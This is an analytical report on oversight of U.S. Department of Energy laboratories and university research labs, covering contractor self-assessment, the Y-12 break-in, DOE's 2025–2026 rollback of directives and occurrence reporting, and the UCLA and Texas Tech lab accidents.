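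The university or company that holds the contract also reviews the laboratory, often through a board with its own safety committee. It can bring in experts from its other sites who have no stake in the project under review. But it also benefits from a favourable report, because it earns the fee and its name is on the contract.

### How DOE decides where to look

Under the 2011 order, DOE officials adjust their scrutiny to the hazard and to how well the contractor's system works. If a laboratory has a good record of finding its own problems, the local DOE office may read or observe its assessments instead of repeating them. Officials are supposed to pay extra attention to work that could cause a very serious accident, such as handling plutonium.

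To do this, DOE has to tell a good assurance system from a bad one, and the number of problems a contractor reports is a poor guide. Suppose two laboratories each have 100 faulty machine guards. The first has recorded 80 of them and the second only 20, so the second looks safer by that measure.

Federal inspectors could detect the difference by searching both sites before looking at the records. If they find 10 faulty guards at each, about 8 should already be in the first laboratory's records, but only about 2 in the second's. They can then estimate the true total at each site by dividing the number of faulty guards on record by the share of their own findings that were already recorded. This gives 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 at the first laboratory and 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 at the second. The estimate will be too low if the inspectors and the contractor tend to miss the same guards, such as those in rooms that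 few people enter.

So DOE needs people who can search part of the site themselves and who know enough to recognise what they find, because it can't judge a contractor's self-assessment by reading more of it.

### What stands behind the contractor's word

DOE's local offices have staff at the laboratories and plants who walk through the buildings, watch work and read the contractor's reports. At nuclear facilities, these staff, called facility representatives, may come to know the equipment and operators very well, but they may also get used to conditions that would alarm a newcomer. DOE headquarters therefore sends separate teams to do independent assessments, such as the 2026 assessment at SLAC.

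DOE can fine contractors for breaking its nuclear and worker safety rules, and it is more lenient with those that find and report their own violations. Congress has limited a non-profit contractor's yearly fines for nuclear violations to the fee the contractor earns. DOE can also withhold part of the fee, as it did with the University of California after the 2004 halt at Los Alamos. The risk of losing money gives contractors a reason to prevent accidents, but also to understate how serious they were.

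The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which is outside DOE, advises the Energy Secretary on defence nuclear sites. The law describes the Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these sites, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a set of slides by a DOE official (Sosson, 2026).

### The break-in at Y-12

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. They reached the building where the government stores highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the building, splashed it with blood and hammered on the wall. Guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

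DOE's Inspector General reported on the break-in the following month. Security equipment, including a camera that should have shown the intruders, had been out of order for months, and guards had become used to false alarms. Neither the contractor's managers nor the federal officials overseeing them had acted on early signs of these weaknesses.

Some of the officials had known about the growing backlog of repairs. They told the Inspector General they believed they could no longer intervene because NNSA had begun relying on contractor assurance, an approach known as "eyes on, hands off". A task force that NNSA appointed after the break-in also criticised federal staff for relying on the contractor's own data instead of testing how the guards and equipment performed.

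The break-in was a security failure, but NNSA used contractor assurance to oversee safety as well. Contractor assurance failed in two ways that need different remedies. Better self-assessment might have given the officials more information about the cameras and alarms, but it would not have helped with the repairs they already knew about, because they thought it was no longer their job to demand them.

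In May 2015, almost three years after the break-in, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that NNSA still had no complete policy on how its staff should use information from contractors' assurance systems. Local offices had written their own procedures, which differed. NNSA had also stopped a headquarters process for checking whether each contractor's system was good enough to rely on, and it had not determined whether it had enough qualified staff for the oversight its policy required. It was still deciding how closely to oversee contractors based on its trust in them, without a consistent way to judge how much trust each had earned.

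### The case against too much oversight

Two groups of outside experts made nearly the opposite complaint in the same years. In 2014 a panel created by Congress and led by the former aerospace executive Norman Augustine and the retired admiral Richard Mies published *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise*. The panel found that NNSA's relationship with its laboratories had broken down. NNSA was supposed to treat the laboratories as trusted partners and agree on goals with them, but its officials were checking individual transactions against a mass of rules. Many officials could delay or refuse a decision, and few were clearly responsible for getting the work done. The panel wanted DOE to replace award fees with fixed fees so that the two sides would spend less time arguing over performance ratings.

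A second commission, led by Jared Cohon and T. J. Glauthier, reviewed all 17 national laboratories and published *Securing America's Future* in 2015. It also found that oversight had become too transactional. Different DOE offices inspected the same activities and asked for similar data, and answering them took time and money away from research. The commission recommended giving laboratories more freedom in how they worked and holding them responsible for the results. It thought DOE's Office of Science, which oversees most of the non-weapons laboratories, was already much better at this than NNSA.

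These complaints can be reconciled with the Y-12 findings, because a plant can have inspectors asking for documents every week while nobody tests whether a guard will respond to an alarm. Reducing duplicate inspections could free people to do such tests. But both groups were describing a bargain in which the contractor gets more freedom and DOE can still find out how well the contractor is using it. If DOE gives up both the rules and the inspectors, it grants that freedom without keeping a way to check how it is used.

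### The reactor orders of 2025

The new administration began loosening DOE's control of the laboratories within weeks of taking office. In March 2025, the Energy Secretary's memorandum *Strengthening National Laboratory Efficiency and Mission Execution* (Wright, 2025) raised the limit on construction projects that laboratories could manage under delegated authority from $50 million to $300 million. For projects of up to $1 billion, DOE would do its own reviews only at certain decision points, as long as they continued to go well.

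In May 2025 President Trump ordered DOE to set up a programme for private companies' experimental reactors and approve at least three, with the goal of having them running by 4 July 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally regulates commercial reactors, but DOE can regulate its own, and it extended this power to the programme's reactors, even those outside its laboratories.

DOE then rewrote its requirements for the reactors, according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). The department must invite public comment before it changes a federal regulation, but not before it changes its internal orders. During the autumn and winter, it produced over a dozen new orders. Together they were more than 750 pages shorter than the originals, with only about a third of the text left.

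Page counts are a crude measure, since a long document may be repetitive, but DOE also changed the substance of its rules. It raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation. It stopped requiring an engineer for each critical safety system. It also loosened protections for groundwater and cut hundreds of pages on security.

DOE also dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" even when doses are already below the legal limit. A lawyer who used to work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told NPR that this could allow thinner concrete shielding and longer shifts. Kathryn Huff, who led DOE's nuclear energy office until 2024, agreed that the principle was worth reconsidering, because people had often taken it beyond what was reasonable. Emily Caffrey, a radiation safety specialist at the University of Alabama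 at Birmingham, thought the principle had cost the industry money but had not been especially troublesome.

The radiation principle is open to real debate, and DOE could have held that debate in public. Instead, it shared the orders with the ten companies in the programme before anyone else knew they existed. DOE told NPR that these were early copies, shared to speed up reviews while maintaining safety, but the copies that reporters saw had "Approved" on the cover and were not marked as drafts. Some omitted the radiation principle as early as August 2025, months before Wright approved its removal in January 2026. After a freedom of information request, DOE told reporters that the orders were on an Idaho National Laboratory website, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*.

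### Project Velocity

The reactor orders applied to one programme, but Project Velocity, which DOE later renamed the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative, covered the directives that govern the laboratories and weapons plants. It grew out of a memorandum of 17 October 2025, and by the following spring DOE was reviewing about 80 orders. Mark Davis, a deputy director of Los Alamos, told the county council that the aim was to meet the nation's needs more efficiently and at a reasonable cost, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026).

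DOE announced the first results on 13 August 2026 in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026). The department described the old requirements as outdated and duplicative, and promised to maintain strong oversight and strong protections for workers and the public. Wright said that removing unnecessary barriers would give scientists, engineers and technicians more freedom to work on their missions. DOE also appealed to three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and other reviewers.

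The appeal has some basis, since the commissions of 2014 and 2015 wanted fewer overlapping rules. But GAO's 2015 report called for NNSA to be clearer about how it would check its contractors, and reducing the number of rules does not by itself make that clearer.

Published counts of the changes differ. Berkeley Lab told its staff that the first phase revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of them in its own contract. In their letter to the Inspector General, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 50, with 46 revised and four cancelled. DOE did not give a number in its announcement.

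Mergers may explain much of the gap. On 18 August DOE removed eight orders from Fermilab's contract. Four dealt with security, and a single new order on the whole security programme took effect the same day. The other four covered occurrence reports, injury statistics, technical standards and professional disagreements about safety. They have no obvious replacement on the list and could be the four cancellations in the letter. Berkeley Lab's total would be higher if it also counted orders that DOE had merged into others. This is only an inference, because neither count comes with a list of the orders, and the four security orders would account for only about half of the difference.

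A year before the August package, on 19 August 2025, DOE removed O 226.1B, the oversight order that described assurance systems, from Fermilab's contract. The list gives no reason for the removal and no successor, although other terms of the contract may still require an assurance system. The Berkeley laboratory's assurance office still operates and is managing the change to the new directives.

Some of the loosening began before Wright and the change of administration. In December 2024, DOE stopped requiring nuclear facilities to follow an industry standard for quality assurance and removed its requirements for safety software. According to its yearly letter on DOE's standards, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) warned that these changes could make safety controls less reliable and leave DOE's local offices with more to check. DOE showed no interest in reversing them.

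In 2025 the Board began to see less of what DOE was drafting. Under a 2022 agreement, DOE had promised to tell the Board about planned changes and include it in the department's review process. One result was a draft facility safety order in which DOE addressed many of the Board's concerns. By March 2026 the Board knew so little about DOE's plans that it could not list the standards it would review that year. It asked for the drafts within 30 days, and in July it told Congress that it still lacked many of them. A new version of the facility safety order took effect at Fermilab in August with the rest of the package.

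### The request for an investigation

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published the letter that Murray and Kaptur sent to DOE's acting Inspector General, Sarah Nelson, on 20 November. They are the senior minority members of the Senate and House subcommittees that write DOE's budget, so they can influence its funding but can't order an evaluation on their own.

They asked who had taken part in the changes and whether contractors had proposed or written any of the new wording. Part of the answer is already public. DOE worked with "laboratory leaders", who are the contractor's employees at all but one of the laboratories. These leaders know which rules waste their staff's time, and DOE would have been foolish not to ask them. But they also benefit from lighter supervision, and DOE has not explained who argued against it.

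Murray and Kaptur also asked what safety analysis DOE had done before making the changes, whether it had made them mainly to cut costs, and whether it could still supervise its contractors and detect accidents, delays and cost overruns early. According to their letter, DOE presents the overhaul as a move from "procedural compliance to performance-based accountability". To judge a laboratory by its performance instead of its compliance with procedures, officials need comparable figures on accidents and injuries. The letter's best point is its claim that DOE has eliminated its standard reports of both.

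They asked for a briefing within 30 days on how the Inspector General planned to proceed. No reply has become public so far.

### Fewer people to check

DOE was losing overseers while it was giving contractors more discretion. NNSA's federal workforce fell nearly 12%, from 1,991 to 1,755, between the first quarter of fiscal year 2025 and the second quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to a GAO report covered by Defense Daily. Over the same period, its workload rose to its highest level since the Cold War. Not all of these employees inspected contractors, so the figure doesn't show how much inspection NNSA lost.

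GAO has more specific figures for Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington state. Federal staff there oversee a cleanup that contractors carry out for nearly $3 billion a year. The number of federal staff fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal year 2025, according to Cary's *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*. (That is a fall of 31%, not the 37% in the headline.) Those who left included 29 engineers and scientists whom GAO considered critical to the mission. About 13,000 people have badges to work at the site, most of them for contractors and subcontractors.

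DOE can't replace such people quickly. A Hanford employee may still count as new after two to five years, and a project director can take up to ten years to qualify for certain projects. Across DOE's cleanup sites, 59 vacant posts were of high concern because they were key to safety. Officials told GAO that no work had stopped because of the vacancies. This was partly because DOE had hired support contractors and moved some of the federal staff's work to the site contractors.

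*The DOE reorganization's impact on nuclear* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that the Office of Enterprise Assessments, DOE's independent assessment office, disappeared from the department's organisation chart in November 2025, and that DOE did not explain what the reorganisation would mean. But the assessments have continued: DOE teams examined SLAC in early 2026 and published a review of safety systems at Los Alamos. In August, a new version of the order on independent oversight took effect at Fermilab. DOE seems to have kept the function, though it is unclear whether the assessors have as many people or as much independence as before.

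NNSA has ended one of its checks on how well it oversees nuclear safety, a review that a senior nuclear safety official at its headquarters had run every two years for nearly two decades. In December 2025 it cancelled the directives that governed the reviews, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The reviews provided a kind of expert support that NNSA had promised in response to the Board's 2004 recommendation on oversight. They were a way to catch failures like those at Y-12, where federal officials needed checking as well as the contractor.

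With only one member, the Board could do less to fill the gap. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that it had lost its quorum in January 2025. It kept the power to issue formal recommendations for another year, according to The Spokesman-Review.

The Board's staff can still investigate and write to DOE, but DOE often doesn't answer their letters. In July 2025 the Board asked for briefings twice a year on DOE's workforce changes, and a year later DOE had not replied, according to the Board's report to Congress. DOE also failed to send its yearly report on criticality safety, the specialty in which Los Alamos had lost most of its analysts before the 2013 pause. It completed a special study of plutonium bomb core production but did not give the Board a copy.

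At Pantex, NNSA approved permanent exemptions from parts of the basic nuclear safety regulation for two projects, then refused to show the Board the technical reviews behind them. Exemptions can be reasonable where a rule doesn't fit the work, but the Board can't tell whether these are without seeing the reviews. On 26 March 2026, NNSA also stopped sending the Board its local office's weekly report on what is happening at Y-12. The Board asked for the report again the next day, and NNSA refused in April.

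## Reporting accidents and near misses across the laboratories

Contractors at Department of Energy (DOE) sites may have to file a standard "occurrence report" after an accident, a near miss or a breach of limits. The reports are kept in a shared database, the Occurrence Reporting and Processing System (ORPS). DOE introduced rules on these reports for all its sites in 1990, according to its *ORPS Training Module 1* (2018).

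### What contractors had to report

The Department of Energy's *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017) was the version of the rules that applied until 2026. It set out 70 criteria in ten groups, from injuries and fires to damaged nuclear weapons and letters from outside regulators, and assigned each criterion one of three levels. The table gives examples, deadlines and the number of reports in fiscal years 2022 to 2025.

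| Level | Examples | First notice to DOE | Written report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A death, contact with a live circuit, being one lost control away from a possible criticality accident | Within 2 hours of grading | 2 business days, then a final report within 60 days | 369 |
| Low | Most broken bones, nuclear safety equipment that fails when needed | Within 2 hours of grading | 10 business days | 2,309 |
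| Informational | A near miss, a small fire in a nuclear facility | By the end of the next business day | 10 business days | 1,349 |

The levels reflected potential as well as actual harm. If an electrician touched a live wire and felt a mild shock, the event was High-level because the contact could have killed her. If she slipped on the stairs and broke her wrist, the event was normally Low.

The order counted an event as a near miss only if something unexpected physically happened and luck was the main reason nobody suffered a reportable injury. A wrench that falls ten metres and lands beside a worker is a near miss, but one caught by a safety net is not. Managers could still report the second case under a catch-all criterion for events they thought important to safety.

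DOE put near misses at the lowest reporting level, Informational, and its programme offices could let sites keep reports at that level in their own records instead of the shared database. The shared database has 288 near misses for the four years, but the true number is probably higher.

### Deadlines and causes

Staff had two hours from discovering an event to assign its level, and debating whether it was reportable did not extend the deadline. Making the site safe came first, and the order allowed a late report if meeting the deadline was not practical.

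After a High-level event, the contractor had to submit a final report listing the causes it had identified, their standard codes, and the corrective actions. DOE's representative at the facility then had 14 days to approve or reject the report. For lesser events, contractors followed their own procedures. DOE automatically posted final reports for the public, and contractors had to leave out classified and sensitive information.

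The codes let analysts search for the same cause at different sites, but the people who assigned the codes usually worked for the contractor. At Berkeley Lab, the director of the division where an event happened was normally responsible for reporting it. The safety division helped grade and investigate the event, and submitted the report. This arrangement used the knowledge of the people closest to the work, but did little to correct the habit Matthews had noticed of holding only the operators to account.

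### An injury at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a telehandler's truss boom struck and injured a worker. A telehandler is a forklift with an extending arm, and a truss boom is an attachment for lifting long loads. An accidental blow from machinery would probably count as a High-level event. If so, the contractor had at most four hours to grade the injury and notify DOE's representative, and two business days to file a written account. The final report had to include any lessons the contractor drew.

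DOE's enforcement office also pursued the case under the worker safety regulation and found the company Engert in violation on 26 August 2026 (Department of Energy, *Final Notice of Violation, Engert, LLC*, 2026). The notice holds one company responsible, but another laboratory with the same attachment needs to know why the boom hit someone and what would have prevented it. DOE shares that kind of information through a separate system.

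### How a warning reaches another site

DOE reissued the rules for this system on 5 August 2026 in *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* (2026). Contractors must submit a lesson to a shared database if it is relevant to other sites and could prevent an accident, improve performance or save money. They can also submit good practices.

Suppose a laboratory finds counterfeit bolts on a ventilation fan that is part of a nuclear building's safety equipment. The 2017 reporting order required the laboratory to report the bolts' manufacturer, part number and quantity, and how it found them. DOE's headquarters safety office can put these details in a data sheet and notify people who have registered for such alerts. A buyer at another site can then search the stockroom for the same part.

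For broader problems, headquarters can issue an alert at one of three levels. The Deputy Secretary issues Level 1 alerts, and DOE's offices must report what their sites have done in response and confirm that they have met, or will meet, the requirements. The head of the safety office issues Level 2 alerts, which list actions that sites must take, although these are only recommendations for NNSA's weapons sites. Level 3 alerts inform senior managers of a problem and require no reply.

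Contractors have to check alerts at all three levels for relevance and "consider" using them. A contractor can therefore read a Level 3 alert, wrongly decide it doesn't apply and never have to explain why. DOE had already listed learning from work among the weakest parts of ISM in 2005. The new order requires DOE's offices to assess whether their programmes for sharing lessons are effective. They could do this by taking an old warning to the workshop and checking whether anyone had acted on it, since the number of lessons in the database doesn't show whether anyone uses them.

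The order also says that contracts to operate DOE facilities must include its requirements. But Fermilab's list of binding directives includes neither the new version of the order nor the one it replaced.

### Why a rise in reports is hard to read

Report counts are also an unreliable guide to changes over time, just as they are to differences between laboratories. If a laboratory has 200 near misses and staff report 40% of them, it records 80. If it later has 150 and staff report 70%, it records 105. Reports have risen by almost a third, although the laboratory has become safer.

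Staff may stay quiet about an event because they fear a shutdown or the loss of a fee. They may also honestly disagree about whether it needs to be reported, as operators at PF-4 did in 2013.

Comparing events that are hard to hide with those that depend on someone speaking up can help show whether a rise in reports reflects more candour or worse safety. If near-miss reports rise while hospital admissions and large fires stay level, people are probably reporting more, but if both kinds of event rise, the work may be getting more dangerous. The Department of Energy's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026) has enough detail for a rough comparison.

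| Reports by fiscal year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 947 | 1,104 | 1,059 | 917 |
| High level | 81 | 97 | 94 | 97 |
| Faults in nuclear safety equipment | 195 | 266 | 182 | 98 |
| Electricity and other hazardous energy | 171 | 191 | 225 | 204 |
| Injuries and harmful exposures | 129 | 152 | 162 | 136 |
| People contaminated with radioactive material | 11 | 11 | 17 | 18 |
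| Near misses | 74 | 78 | 67 | 69 |

The total number of reports fell by 187 between 2023 and 2025. Most of the decline was in reports of faults in nuclear safety equipment, which fell by 168. High-level reports did not fall, and reports of contaminated people rose, although the numbers are small.

The rise in 2023 is just as hard to interpret. It coincided with a cluster of reports from one site about faults in a fire protection system. The system may have been getting worse, staff may have been inspecting it more carefully, or both. To find out, someone would have to read the reports and talk to the people at the site.

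The Department of Energy warned readers not to judge performance or causes from these counts. It recommended adjusting them for hours worked but did not do so itself. NNSA's sites filed 45% of the reports and the Office of Science's sites filed 13%, but it's impossible to tell which were safer without knowing the hours worked and the hazards at each.

### Injury rates since 1996

DOE records injuries to its own employees and those of its contractors in another database, according to its *CAIRS Fiscal Years 2021-2025 In Review* (2025). Injury rates are easier to compare than occurrence reports because employers count most injuries that need more than first aid and divide the total by the hours worked.

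The figures seem at first to favour ISM. At Los Alamos, the rate of injuries and illnesses fell by 75% between 1996, when DOE adopted the system, and 2001. Over the same period, the rate in American private industry fell by 23%, from 7.4 per 100 workers to 5.7, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

But one laboratory's record can't establish what caused the improvement. Los Alamos started with a high rate and might have improved anyway. Injuries were falling across industry, and DOE was also using inspections and contract terms to press its contractors on safety. A contractor can lower its rate by preventing injuries, by moving people out of dangerous work, or by treating more cases as first aid so that they no longer count. The Los Alamos rate also rose again after 2001, while ISM was still in force. A better test would have compared sites that adopted ISM at different times, adjusting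 for the kind of work they did.

### Why injuries say little about disasters

Injuries are common enough to show a trend. A laboratory with 10,000 workers and an annual rate of 1 injury per 100 workers has about 100 injuries a year. If that number falls to 70, managers can be fairly confident that the drop is not just luck.

Disasters are so rare that managers can learn almost nothing from a clean ten-year record about whether the risk has doubled. If the yearly chance of a disaster rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, a laboratory would still have a 98% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 99% before.

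Routine injuries and serious accidents often have different causes. A campaign against falls on icy paths may reduce the injury rate without making it less likely that someone will put too much plutonium in a glovebox.

Reports of lost safeguards are more useful for this purpose. Between 2022 and 2025, contractors filed 24 reports about criticality controls and 182 about breaches of other safety limits and controls at nuclear facilities. Each concerned a weakness in a safeguard against a much worse accident. Managers can learn from these reports even if there are too few to show a reliable trend, as long as staff file them.

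### What DOE removed in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, as part of a wider overhaul of its directives, DOE removed two reporting orders from Fermilab's contract, 232.2A on occurrences and 231.1B on injuries. Other contractors may still have to report until DOE amends their contracts. Berkeley Lab told its staff in August that it would take weeks or months to update its own procedures to match the overhaul.

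As well as covering injuries, Order 231.1B required sites to submit workers' radiation monitoring records by 31 March each year, according to the Department of Energy's *Radiation Exposure Monitoring Systems Data Submittal Notification* (2024). It also required a yearly environmental report from each site. The Department of Energy (2026) still cited the order in its May guidance on preparing those reports.

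There is no sign of a DOE-wide replacement for either order. One office already had its own rules for occurrences. DOE's *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025) replaced Order 232.2A at the facilities it covered. If other offices also write their own rules, contractors may keep reporting, but their reports will be harder to compare or combine.

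Several other duties remain:

- Fermilab's contract still includes the order on accident investigations. It also has a new version of the order on emergencies, the Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Emergency Management System* (2026).
- Other agencies still require reports of large chemical releases, some transport accidents and defects in certain packages for radioactive material.
- DOE's nuclear safety regulation requires contractors to tell the department if they find that a building's safety analysis may be wrong.
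- The radiation protection regulation requires contractors to monitor workers who may receive significant doses.

These rules cover many of the worst events, but they would miss much of what contractors used to report at the lower levels. For example, a dropped wrench that lands beside a worker is not an emergency, and contractors would not have to report it to any outside agency.

DOE can also still enforce its worker safety regulation, and it issued the Oak Ridge notice eight days after changing Fermilab's contract. But in January 2026 it proposed removing several sections of that regulation to help companies develop new reactors, according to AIHA's *DOE Proposes Changes to Worker Health, Safety Regulations* (2026). Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026) reports that DOE expected the changes to save money and improve "worker engagement".

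### The argument over the reporting orders

When DOE announced the August overhaul, it argued only in general terms against duplicative rules and did not explain why it was eliminating the two reporting orders. Requiring fewer reports may have been reasonable, since only 9% of those filed between 2022 and 2025 were High-level and contractors already had to track problems in their own systems. But DOE could have cut the paperwork by dropping some of the minor criteria while keeping a common form for serious events and near misses.

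In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, Murray and Kaptur also asked whether losing comparable data could cost taxpayers more in the long run. The Department of Energy's own documents support their concern. *Approved Interpretation Guidance for DOE M 232.1-1A*, written for an earlier version of the rules, called consistent reporting across all sites "essential" for finding trends. As recently as January 2026, the department described ORPS as "foundational".

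The lessons-learned order that DOE reissued in August also assumes that occurrence reports will continue. It directs headquarters to look for trends in them and lists daily summaries as one way to share the results. If contractors stop filing the reports, headquarters will have to rely on accident investigations and whatever lessons the sites decide to share.

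## University laboratories: the professor as the responsible person

American universities have never had a shared accident database like the one DOE kept for its laboratories. They also depend much more on the principal investigator (PI) to notice and deal with dangers. A committee must approve some biological research in advance, but a chemist can often start a dangerous experiment without asking anyone outside their research group.

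### How the rules divide responsibility

OSHA's laboratory standard requires employers to have a chemical hygiene plan that sets out safety procedures, protective measures and training, and names an officer to oversee it. The plan must also list the work that needs approval before it starts, but the employer decides what goes on that list. A university can therefore meet the standard while leaving nearly every decision to its principal investigators.

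California has its own version of the standard, which also binds public universities. To comply, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wrote a manual that made each PI primarily responsible for their laboratory. The PI had to train the staff, write procedures for the group's particular hazards, choose protective equipment and make sure people worked safely. The safety office gave advice and general training, and inspected each laboratory about once a year.

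The university divided the work this way because the PI chooses the experiments and knows the chemistry. UCLA's safety office had about 20 inspectors for roughly 2,000 laboratories, so they could not have understood every experiment. But a PI also has to be in the laboratory often enough to supervise, know how accidents happen, and have some reason to spend time preventing them. Universities hire and promote professors mainly for their research, so they can easily end up with PIs who meet none of these last three conditions.

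### The fire at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate at UCLA, was using a plastic syringe to draw up tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire on contact with air. The plunger came out of the syringe, and the liquid spilled onto her and ignited. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

Her supervisor, the chemistry professor Patrick Harran, had joined UCLA that July with $3.2 million to set up his laboratory. Baudendistel (2009), an investigator for California's workplace safety agency, found in *University of California Los Angeles, Investigation Report* that the university gave new PIs no safety training. Harran said nobody had discussed his safety duties with him. He had signed a form among his appointment papers saying he had read the safety handbook, but he could not remember seeing the handbook.

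On Sangji's first day, Harran watched her transfer a small amount of a less dangerous liquid, and he thought tert-butyllithium required the same technique. She first used tert-butyllithium four days later. Harran assumed that Paul Hurley, an experienced researcher in the group, had shown her how, but never checked. Hurley said he had probably helped her but could not remember doing so. He had never read the manufacturer's instructions closely and had pulled the plunger out of a plastic syringe a few times himself, though probably not with a liquid that ignites in air. Harran described such techniques as "lore" that chemists pass from one generation to the next, but they can pass on bad habits in the same way.

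On the morning of the fire, Harran knew that Sangji was about to run a larger version of the reaction, but not how much larger. She was trying to draw about 53 millilitres into a 60-millilitre syringe. A chemist at the manufacturer told Baudendistel that the safe limit for a plastic syringe of that size was 30 millilitres. Harran considered the scale of the reaction appropriate, but admitted that drawing 50 millilitres into such a syringe was "pushing it".

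Sangji's previous employer, the chemical company Norac Pharma, had supervised her much more closely. She watched her supervisor do each new experiment and then repeated it with the supervisor present. This takes an experienced chemist's time, but a supervisor who had watched her handle tert-butyllithium could have noticed that the syringe was nearly full and that she wasn't wearing a lab coat.

UCLA's safety office had inspected the laboratory on 30 October and noticed that people there were not wearing lab coats. Harran asked to put off the corrections until his group moved to its permanent rooms, and the inspector agreed. Harran doubted the finding and believed that the university did not require coats. The inspector had started inspecting only that month, and the chemistry department had about 250 laboratories.

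The office's managers disagreed about what it could do. Its director said that inspectors could close a laboratory if they saw something serious, but he could not remember a case. The laboratory safety manager said that inspectors had no power to enforce their findings, and that if a PI ignored a report, they wrote another. He had noticed in 2000 that protective equipment was often missing, and he found the same problem four years later. He said, "If the professors didn't enforce it, nobody did."

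There had also been two recent warnings. In November 2007 a graduate student spilled alcohol near a flame and spent about a week in hospital with burns. Another was burned and badly cut when a reaction exploded on 22 December 2008, a week before Sangji's fire. Neither was wearing a lab coat. The safety office investigated the first accident but took no wider action because such spills were a familiar problem.

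### The criminal case and its settlement

Baudendistel concluded that Harran had disregarded obvious dangers and recommended charging both him and the university with involuntary manslaughter. In December 2011 the district attorney instead charged them with wilfully breaking workplace safety rules and causing a death. This was thought to be the first American criminal case over an accident in a university laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

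University officials called the charges outrageous. They pointed out that the state's first inquiry had led to fines of nearly $32,000 but had found no wilful violation, the Los Angeles Times (2012) reported. They and Harran also described Sangji as a seasoned chemist. In a statement quoted in Berkeley Science Review's *Risky business* (2013), Harran said she had worked with such chemicals before, but that he had underestimated how well she understood the care they needed. (He presumably meant overestimated.)

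The evidence suggests that Sangji had little experience with this kind of work. Her undergraduate adviser and Norac both said she had never handled liquids that ignite in air, and her notebook showed she had done this reaction only once before. It is harder to say whether Harran wilfully broke the law. He believed that a capable colleague had trained her, and no court ever decided whether relying on that belief was a crime.

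The university settled first. Under the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Prosecution Enforcement Agreement*, its governing body, the regents, accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory and promised $500,000 for a scholarship in Sangji's name. The prosecutors dropped the charges against the regents. The four-year agreement covered chemistry and biochemistry laboratories at UCLA and nine other campuses, and changed several parts of the PI's role:

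- New PIs had to complete safety training before they could run a laboratory or supervise anyone.
- The most experienced people in the group had to write the procedures for certain dangerous chemicals, and the PI and everyone who used a procedure had to sign it.
- If a researcher wanted to run a reaction on a larger scale than the reviewers had considered, the procedure needed another review and the PI's approval.
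- At UCLA, nobody could handle liquids like tert-butyllithium alone, and the safety office had to stop any activity that could imminently cause serious injury.

Harran reached his own settlement in June 2014. He accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory and agreed to pay $10,000, do 800 hours of community service and teach chemistry to school students, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA professor reaches settlement in 2008 lab fire case* (2014). He had faced up to four and a half years in prison. In September 2018 a judge dismissed the charges nine months early, over the district attorney's objections, as Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran* reported.

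The agreement with the university probably did more for safety than the case against Harran. A prosecution may frighten other PIs into paying attention, but it may also teach them to say little after an accident. The agreement gave PIs specific things to do and made the safety office use a power that its managers had not agreed it had.

### The explosion at Texas Tech

At Texas Tech University, the principal investigators knew about the danger and had set a limit, but they never wrote it down. On 7 January 2010, a graduate student lost three fingers and injured an eye when a compound exploded while he was stirring it. His group was making new explosives for a government programme on detecting them. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot enforce safety rules, examined the case in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*.

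The two PIs had told some students to make no more than 100 milligrams at a time and assumed that senior students would tell the newcomers. None of the students interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

The students needed more than the 100-milligram limit for their tests. One test involved repeatedly dropping a hammer on samples of 15 to 20 milligrams from different heights, so a 100-milligram batch would have been enough for only five or six drops. The students also worried that separate batches might not be identical. They decided to make one batch of about 10 grams, 100 times the limit, without asking the PIs.

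They had noticed that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet, and assumed the same was true of a large amount. The senior student put about half the batch in a mortar, added a solvent and gently broke up the lumps. He took off his goggles when he had finished, but then went back to stir the compound once more.

The group had come close to a similar accident about three years earlier, when a student confused his units and made 30 grams of an explosive. A PI found out at a group meeting and immediately divided it into smaller amounts. The student who was later injured saw this. Nobody reported it outside the research groups. The PIs had a clear warning that students might make far too much, but they still told students the limit only by word of mouth.

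Texas Tech's safety office could not close a laboratory. It often found violations in the chemistry department and reported them to the PI and the department head, but often nobody corrected them. Some PIs thought the inspectors were building a case against them, and some said they could not "babysit" their students. The office reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no authority over the professors.

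The head of department could have insisted on changes, but was also a PI with a laboratory to run. OSHA could not step in, because Texas Tech is a public university. The university had adopted a chemical hygiene plan voluntarily, and neither of the PIs had read all of it.

After the explosion, Texas Tech moved the safety office under the vice president for research, who controls some of the professors' funding. Its biosafety committee began to review work with explosives. The Department of Homeland Security, which paid for the research, began requiring safety plans and independent expert review at every university centre it funded.

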